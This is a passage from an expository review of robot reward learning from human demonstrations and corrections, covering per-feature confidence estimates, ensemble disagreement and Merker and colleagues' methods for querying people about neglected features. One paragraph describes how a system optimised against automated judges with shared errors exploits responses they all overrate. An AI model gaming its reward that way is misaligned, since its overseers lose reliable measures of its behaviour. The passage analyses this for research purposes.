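Bobu and colleagues reach the same conclusion without a calculation and call the problem fundamental. A single demonstration cannot reveal a missing feature if the hypothesis space is expressive enough, and the robot needs plentiful, diverse data. They leave open how a robot should ask people for such data.

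### When the robot cannot wait for more data

More data can correct random false alarms and accidental misses, but a robot cannot wait to collect more while someone is pushing its arm, and a pedestrian may cross its path only once. Bobu and Peng reject extra data as a general solution for this reason, as do Bobu and colleagues in their survey.

Bobu and Peng suggest better models of people instead, which could separate noise from misalignment with fewer observations. Much of this modelling can be done in advance. For example, Laidlaw and Dragan's method computes its distribution over policies before the robot interacts with anyone, without using recordings of people. But it requires a known reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave using their model to infer rewards to future work. Adapting within three minutes is also too slow for a single push.

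A robot that obeys a correction without immediately learning from it can store the correction and decide later what to learn. After several corrections in different situations, it can compute one joint belief from all of them. If they turn out to be random mistakes around a known preference, the robot has lost only some time. If β is still low under every θ, the robot has a much stronger reason to ask for a new feature. Waiting works for a household arm that works with the same person every day, but not for a robot that has to avoid a collision now.

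### Disagreement between neural networks

Disagreement among neural networks is a different warning sign. A designer trains several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and compares their outputs. The networks usually give similar answers for inputs that resemble the training data and different answers for other inputs. Bobu and Peng explain that disagreement suggests an input lies outside the training data and that the robot's learned representation may therefore be misaligned.

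A β estimate compares what the person did with everything the robot's hypotheses could explain, whereas disagreement within an ensemble depends only on the situation, so it can serve as a warning before anybody intervenes. For example, networks trained with cups may disagree about how to carry a wine glass. But they may agree completely about carrying a cup through a familiar kitchen, even if its owner wants the cup lower and no demonstration has shown that preference.

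*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically why agreement is weak evidence of being right. It studies groups of automated judges whose scores serve as a reward. For $J$ judges with scores $r_j$ and an average score $\bar r$, the disagreement is

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

If every judge makes the same error, their average contains it too, so subtracting the average removes the error from $D$. Suppose the true reward is 2 and five judges give scores of 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2. Their disagreement is only 0.02, although their average is wrong by 5. If they instead gave 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their average would be exactly right, but their disagreement would be 2. A similar cancellation in Bayes' rule hides a missing feature.

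Errors that the judges share become dangerous when a system optimises its behaviour against their scores. Optimisation favours responses that all the judges overrate, and averaging more judges with the same error does not help. According to the paper, the judges' scores and their disagreement cannot reveal such an error without an outside reference or further assumptions. For a robot, a person's correction can be that reference, and β measures how badly the correction conflicts with what the robot has learned.

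Large models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. If every model gives a different wrong answer, their disagreement reveals the failure, but if they all give the same wrong answer, it goes unnoticed.

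Disagreement can still be a useful signal. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate how people would respond, and tested whether disagreement among the models predicted when their combined estimate was wrong. For differences between two estimates, disagreement gave an AUC of 0.87, meaning that an invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one in 87% of random pairs. The AUC was 0.16 lower for absolute levels. Using only one model from each family hardly changed the result. However, low disagreement did not guarantee that an estimate was valid. When the researchers referred the most disputed differences to people, about half of the remaining differences were still unresolved at every threshold.

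The uncertainty of the average prediction is a simpler signal than disagreement, and it sometimes catches more errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found this in simulated groups of classifiers when people could review only a fixed number of decisions. *Wrong Together* found that disagreement worked better, with an AUC of only 0.65 for the uncertainty of the combined answer. Designers therefore have to test which signal works for their system. Apart from the work on automated judges, these studies concern language models and classifiers, so their percentages do not carry over directly to a robot's learned reward.

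A robot could use both β and an ensemble. The table shows roughly what each would indicate in four situations.

| Situation | Confidence β | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy input in a familiar scene | Low | Low |
| Missing feature in a familiar scene | Low | Low |
| Missing feature that changes with a known one | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar scene, all features present | High | High |

The ensemble adds information mainly in unfamiliar scenes. It does not distinguish clumsy input from a missing feature, and neither signal reveals the missing feature when a known feature changes along with it.

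The survey by Bobu and colleagues suggests giving people tools to find the misalignment themselves, since they know what they want. Watching the robot is often not enough, because its movements rarely show why it failed. In the laptop case, an arm that keeps away from the laptop may also keep away from the person, and the mistake becomes visible only when one of them moves. If the robot displayed that it had learned to avoid the laptop, the person could correct it before either one moved.

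## Finding which known features the teaching left unclear

A robot can have a feature for everything a person cares about and still learn the wrong weights. Suppose someone guides a robot's arm to demonstrate how to carry a cup and concentrates on keeping the cup upright and low. They also want the arm to stay away from a laptop but pay little attention to this, so the arm passes the laptop at 12 cm in one demonstration and 28 cm in another. The robot has a laptop feature, but it is *underspecified*, meaning that the demonstrations contain almost no information about its weight.

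The confidence estimate does not reveal this problem, because an objective that ignores the laptop explains the demonstrations well and so has a high β. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues therefore examine how consistently the person handled each feature. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, identifies the features that the demonstrations probably neglected so that the robot can ask the person about them.

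### One β for each feature

Merker and colleagues drop the assumption that a person is equally careful about everything and give each feature its own $\beta_i$:

$$P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\Phi_i(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

The exponent is positive because the formula uses rewards instead of costs. If $\beta_i$ is high, the person reliably acts on their preference about feature $i$. If it is near zero, the feature varies as though they had no such preference.

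As with a single β, only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the predictions. Someone who cares about the laptop but did not attend to it might have $\theta_i = 1$ and $\beta_i = 0$, while someone who attended to it but does not care about it might have $\theta_i = 0$ and $\beta_i = 10$. The product is zero for both, so the model predicts the same behaviour from them.

Fixing the length of θ no longer removes the ambiguity. Four features give eight unknown numbers, and the demonstrations can determine only the four products. Fixing the length of θ adds one equation, which leaves three fewer equations than unknowns.

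Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person pays equal attention to every feature, so it assigns a low weight to any feature they handle inconsistently. This is a mistake if the person was distracted rather than indifferent. More demonstrations of the same sort do not help, because a person who finds it hard to watch four things at once will probably neglect the same one again.

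### Variance as a sign of neglect

The robot first calculates how much each feature varies across the $n$ demonstrations:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\Phi_i(\mathbf{x}_j)-\bar\Phi_i\big)^2$$

Here $\bar\Phi_i$ is the feature's average value. A feature the person controls should vary less than one they neglect. But features have different units, and some naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs an expected variance for each.

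Merker and colleagues get these expectations from simulation. For every subset of the features, they simulate a demonstrator who attends closely to those features and ignores the rest. Four features give 16 such demonstrators, and half of them attend to any given feature. Each simulated demonstrator produces 20 demonstrations. The researchers draw ten of these at random, 500 times in all, and record the variance of each feature in each draw. For each feature, they then fit one chi-squared curve to the variances from demonstrators who attended to it and another to the variances from those who ignored it.

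An example with invented numbers shows how the robot uses the two curves. A person gives five demonstrations, in which the arm's average distance from the laptop is 12, 25, 17, 28 and 18 cm. The variance is 41.5 cm². The curves for the laptop have averages of 9 if the person was attending and 100 if not. With five demonstrations, the chi-squared curves have four degrees of freedom, and the ratio of their heights is

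$$\frac{P(\sigma^2\mid\text{neglected})}{P(\sigma^2\mid\text{attended})} = \Big(\frac{9}{100}\Big)^2 e^{\,2\times 41.5\,\left(\frac19-\frac1{100}\right)} \approx 36$$

If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 36/37, or about 97%. The table shows the same calculation for two other features.

| Feature | Variance (cm²) | Average if attended | Average if neglected | Probability of neglect |
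|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 2.5 | 4 | 36 | 4% |
| Distance to the laptop | 41.5 | 9 | 100 | 97% |
| Distance to the person | 41.5 | 40 | 160 | 23% |

The distances to the laptop and to the person have the same variance but lead to opposite conclusions, because a careful demonstrator's distance to the person varies more than their distance to the laptop. If ten demonstrations had given the same variances, the probability that the demonstrator neglected the distance to the person would fall from 23% to 6%.

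The robot then compares whole sets of features. For each set, it multiplies the set's prior probability by the likelihoods of the observed variances, assuming the person neglected exactly those features. In the example, the set with only the laptop has a probability of 72%, and the set with both the laptop and the person has 21%. The robot chooses the most probable set, so it would ask only about the laptop.

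The number of sets doubles with every added feature, from 16 for four features to more than a million for 20. Merker and colleagues give this as one reason to shorten the list first. However, they treat the variances as independent in the likelihood, so if the features are also independent in the prior, the robot can test each feature individually and reach the same answer. It needs to compare whole sets only if the model includes correlations. They acknowledge that real features are often correlated. If the laptop stands beside the person, one careless movement changes both distances, and the robot counts it as two independent pieces of evidence.

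The test also detects only high variance. A laptop at the far edge of the table may be nearly the same distance from the arm in every demonstration because the arm never needs to go near it. Merker and colleagues list such constant features among the causes of underspecification, but their test could classify the laptop's distance as well taught.

### Leaving out what probably does not matter

High variance is normal for a feature nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first asks a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The prompt instructs the model to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it when unsure.

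The filter therefore relies on a guess about what most people want to resolve part of the ambiguity between indifference and inattention. This works for the laptop and the apple but fails for someone with an unusual concern, such as keeping the arm away from a bowl of sourdough. The robot discards that feature before examining the variance, so it never asks the person about it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a similar weakness in its language models, which handle widely shared preferences well but not personal or counterintuitive ones.

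### Asking and then learning from the answer

For each remaining feature that seems neglected, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. If the person was only distracted before, the feature should now follow their preference. If it still varies freely while they are paying attention, they are probably indifferent to it.

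The robot uses different values of $\beta_i$ for the two sets of demonstrations. In the original set, it assigns a low value to the underspecified features and a high value to the others. In the new set, it does the opposite, because the person may now neglect what they controlled before. It then looks for one set of weights that fits both:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\mathbf{x}\in D_{\text{init}}}\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta^{\text{init}}) + \sum_{\mathbf{x}\in D_{\text{extra}}}\log P(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta,\beta^{\text{extra}})$$

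In an example with invented numbers, a person can only pass over the laptop or go around it, the rewards of the two paths differ by the laptop weight, and the low and high values of $\beta_i$ are 0 and 1. The person goes around in five of ten original demonstrations and in nine of ten new ones. If the robot pools them, it infers a weight of $\ln(14/6) \approx 0.85$ from 14 detours out of 20. With separate values of $\beta_i$, it disregards the original ten for this feature and infers $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the person had gone around in only five of the new demonstrations, the weight would be zero, which is correct for someone who is indifferent.

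Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying coffee. The four relevant features were the distances to a laptop, a person and the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, followed by up to five that addressed the robot's question. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 trajectories that ranked highest under it.

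When one feature was underspecified, asking about the predicted feature worked better than asking about random ones, and nearly as well as giving the robot the underspecified feature in advance. It also worked better with two underspecified features, though how much better depended on the pair. When four irrelevant objects were added and the language model filtered the list, the method matched or beat asking about random features in every configuration.

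Neglecting a feature does not always harm the learned reward. When the simulated person neglected the distance to the table, the learned reward was already good before the robot asked any questions, because demonstrations that handled the other three features well also tended to stay near the table. A robot that chose its questions only by variance would still ask about that distance.

The simulated people fitted the method's assumptions closely because they either attended strongly to a feature or ignored it completely, like the demonstrators used to build the reference curves. Real attention can be partial and can shift during a single movement, as Merker and colleagues note, so detection may be harder with real people.

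### Twelve people teach a Franka arm

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real Franka arm carrying a mug. They told everyone to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot after three kinds of request:

- In the unguided condition, the robot just asked for a demonstration.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried out the movement it currently thought best.
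- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The distance to the person was underspecified in one task, and the distance to the laptop was underspecified in the other. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured the change in the learned reward as a fraction of the range of true rewards across the test trajectories.

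| Request | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001). The new demonstrations improved the reward on average only with the explanation, and that improvement was small, about 2% of the range.

The researchers decided in advance which feature was underspecified, so the explanation always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether people can act on a correct diagnosis, but not whether the robot can produce one from human demonstrations. The participants also knew all four goals, so none of them was indifferent to the underspecified feature.

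Much of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate values of $\beta_i$, the explanation condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it the robot does not know what the person was attending to. This is a good reason to trust the new demonstrations on the named feature. But a robot that has detected that the person neglected a feature in the original demonstrations could discount them on that feature whether or not it tells the person.

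The explanation changed what people concentrated on. After the explanation, they reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 tasks. After watching the robot, they emphasised only other features in nine of 24 tasks. This suggests that a single movement often does not show people what the robot has misunderstood.

Their demonstrations changed less consistently. The average distance to the named object was almost the same in every condition, but the differences between participants grew. In the task about the person, the standard deviation across participants was 0.022 without guidance and 0.099 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues think some people took the request to mean staying as far away as possible, while others came closer to show what distance was still acceptable. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

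The explanation did not significantly reduce participants' workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a specific path to correct.

### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration makes the person try again to show a feature they have already found difficult to convey. In Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot instead shows two trajectories and asks which one the person prefers. The diagnosis determines what the robot believes before its first question and what it tells the person to look at.

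The robot edits its Gaussian summary of the demonstrations according to the diagnosis, and Merker and colleagues call the result an *informed prior*. Precision is the inverse of variance, so high precision means the robot is confident about a weight.

| Diagnosis of the feature | Mean of its weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so no value is favoured |
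| Irrelevant | 0 | Higher the more often the language model calls it irrelevant |

To set the precision for irrelevant features, the robot asks the language model about each feature ten times. If most of the answers are "irrelevant", the robot multiplies the fraction of those answers by the median precision of the well-taught features. For example, if that median is 25 and nine of the ten answers are "irrelevant", the precision is 22.5. The prior is then centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 0.21.

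Without these edits, the robot may begin with a confident but wrong belief about the neglected feature, and its first few questions only undo that belief. With them, it is uncertain mainly about the features that still need teaching, and the rule for choosing questions favours those. It picks the pair of trajectories whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights most:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; H(\theta\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(\theta\mid q,Q)\big]$$

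$H$ is the entropy of the robot's belief about the weights, and $q$ is the person's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the weights the robot considers plausible predict trajectory A with 95% probability, and the other half predict trajectory B with 95% probability. The answer then provides about 0.71 bits of information about the weights. If all the plausible weights predict A with 95% probability, the answer provides no information, because neither answer would change the robot's belief about the weights. A comparison between trajectories that differ only in a well-taught feature is close to this second case.

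The robot can also tell the person to focus on the underspecified features. When it interprets the answer, it sets $\beta_i$ to zero for all other features, so the answer affects only the weights of the underspecified ones.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. The informed prior was 13% better than standard active preference learning after five questions, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and underspecified features, and still 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions about the utensil, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

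A partial version of the method that corrected only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full informed prior. Another, which used the Gaussian summary without any edits, did worse than the standard method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected features.

### Twelve people answer the questions

Another 12 people answered questions about the coffee task on a screen. Each person tried all four combinations of prior (standard or informed) and explanation (with or without), answering ten questions for each of two underspecified features. The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). The improvement was about the same with either one alone and largest with both.

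In the simulations, adding an explanation to the standard method had made the final result worse. The difference likely arises because the simulated person weighs all the features reliably without help, which real people watching two moving arms probably cannot do.

The explanation made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose, and reduced the overall workload. But participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not rank the four versions significantly differently. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, while another liked balancing the features without guidance.

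This study also gave the robot the true diagnosis. Participants provided no demonstrations because everyone started from the same simulated set. The results therefore apply to the second half of the process, after the robot has correctly identified the gap.

Answering questions also took far less physical effort than guiding an arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated its physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in the explanation condition of the Franka study (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, a difference that was not significant. These comparisons are rough because they involve different groups of people who did different amounts of teaching.

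### When the diagnosis is wrong

The informed prior makes the robot depend more on its diagnosis. Suppose the demonstrations taught it a table weight of 0.6 with little uncertainty, but the variance test wrongly labels that feature underspecified. The robot then resets the mean to zero and treats every value as equally plausible, discarding a correct estimate. In Merker and colleagues' coffee simulations, a robot with a wrong diagnosis started with a worse reward than one with the true diagnosis, and it needed answers from the person to relearn what it had known.

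Missing a neglected feature could do more lasting harm. If the robot labels the laptop feature well taught, it keeps the misleading weight and its confidence in that weight, so it is unlikely to ask about the laptop. Answers to other questions can still gradually correct the weight, unless the robot's questions come with an explanation telling the person to focus on something else. In that case, the robot ignores whatever the answers imply about the laptop. The same problem arises when the language model rules out a feature that the person cares about.

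Updating the diagnosis as answers arrive would reduce both risks, but Merker and colleagues leave this to future work. They also suggest broadening the explanation once the robot has learned more about the underspecified features, so that later answers can help estimate the other weights too.

A correct diagnosis also cannot fix a poorly designed feature. In a demonstration with a Franka arm carrying a knife past a stove and a cat, the stove feature measured the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still get a good score. Otherwise, with the informed prior, the arm stayed clear of both the stove and the cat after ten simulated answers, whichever one the original demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, it went closer to the neglected one.

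### Concerns outside the list

Both methods assume that the robot's list of candidate features already includes every feature the person cares about. They can find a neglected feature, such as the laptop feature, by calculating the variance of its values, so they cannot find a feature the robot does not have.

They may also misdiagnose the situation. Suppose a person sits in a different place each time and guides the cup around their own body, but the robot has no feature for the cup's distance from the person. The cup's distance from the laptop then varies as a side effect. The robot would conclude that the person had neglected the laptop and ask about it, and even a careful answer would not teach it about the person's body.

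A single β for all features can help here because it responds differently to the two faults. The table shows what a robot would typically find.

| Situation | Single β under the best-fitting weights | Variance of the known features |
|---|---|---|
| Person attends to every feature | High | Low |
| Person neglects a known feature | High | High for that feature |
| Person is indifferent to a known feature | High | High for that feature |
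| Person cares about a missing feature | Often low | Often high for several features |

The robot should therefore check β before interpreting the variances. If β is low under every θ, the robot should first find out whether a feature is missing or the input was just clumsy. Once the person or a language model supplies a new feature, the robot can calculate its values for the demonstrations it already has. If the feature varies about as little across them as it would for an attentive demonstrator, those demonstrations may be enough to learn its weight. If it varies widely, the robot can ask about it as it would any other underspecified feature.
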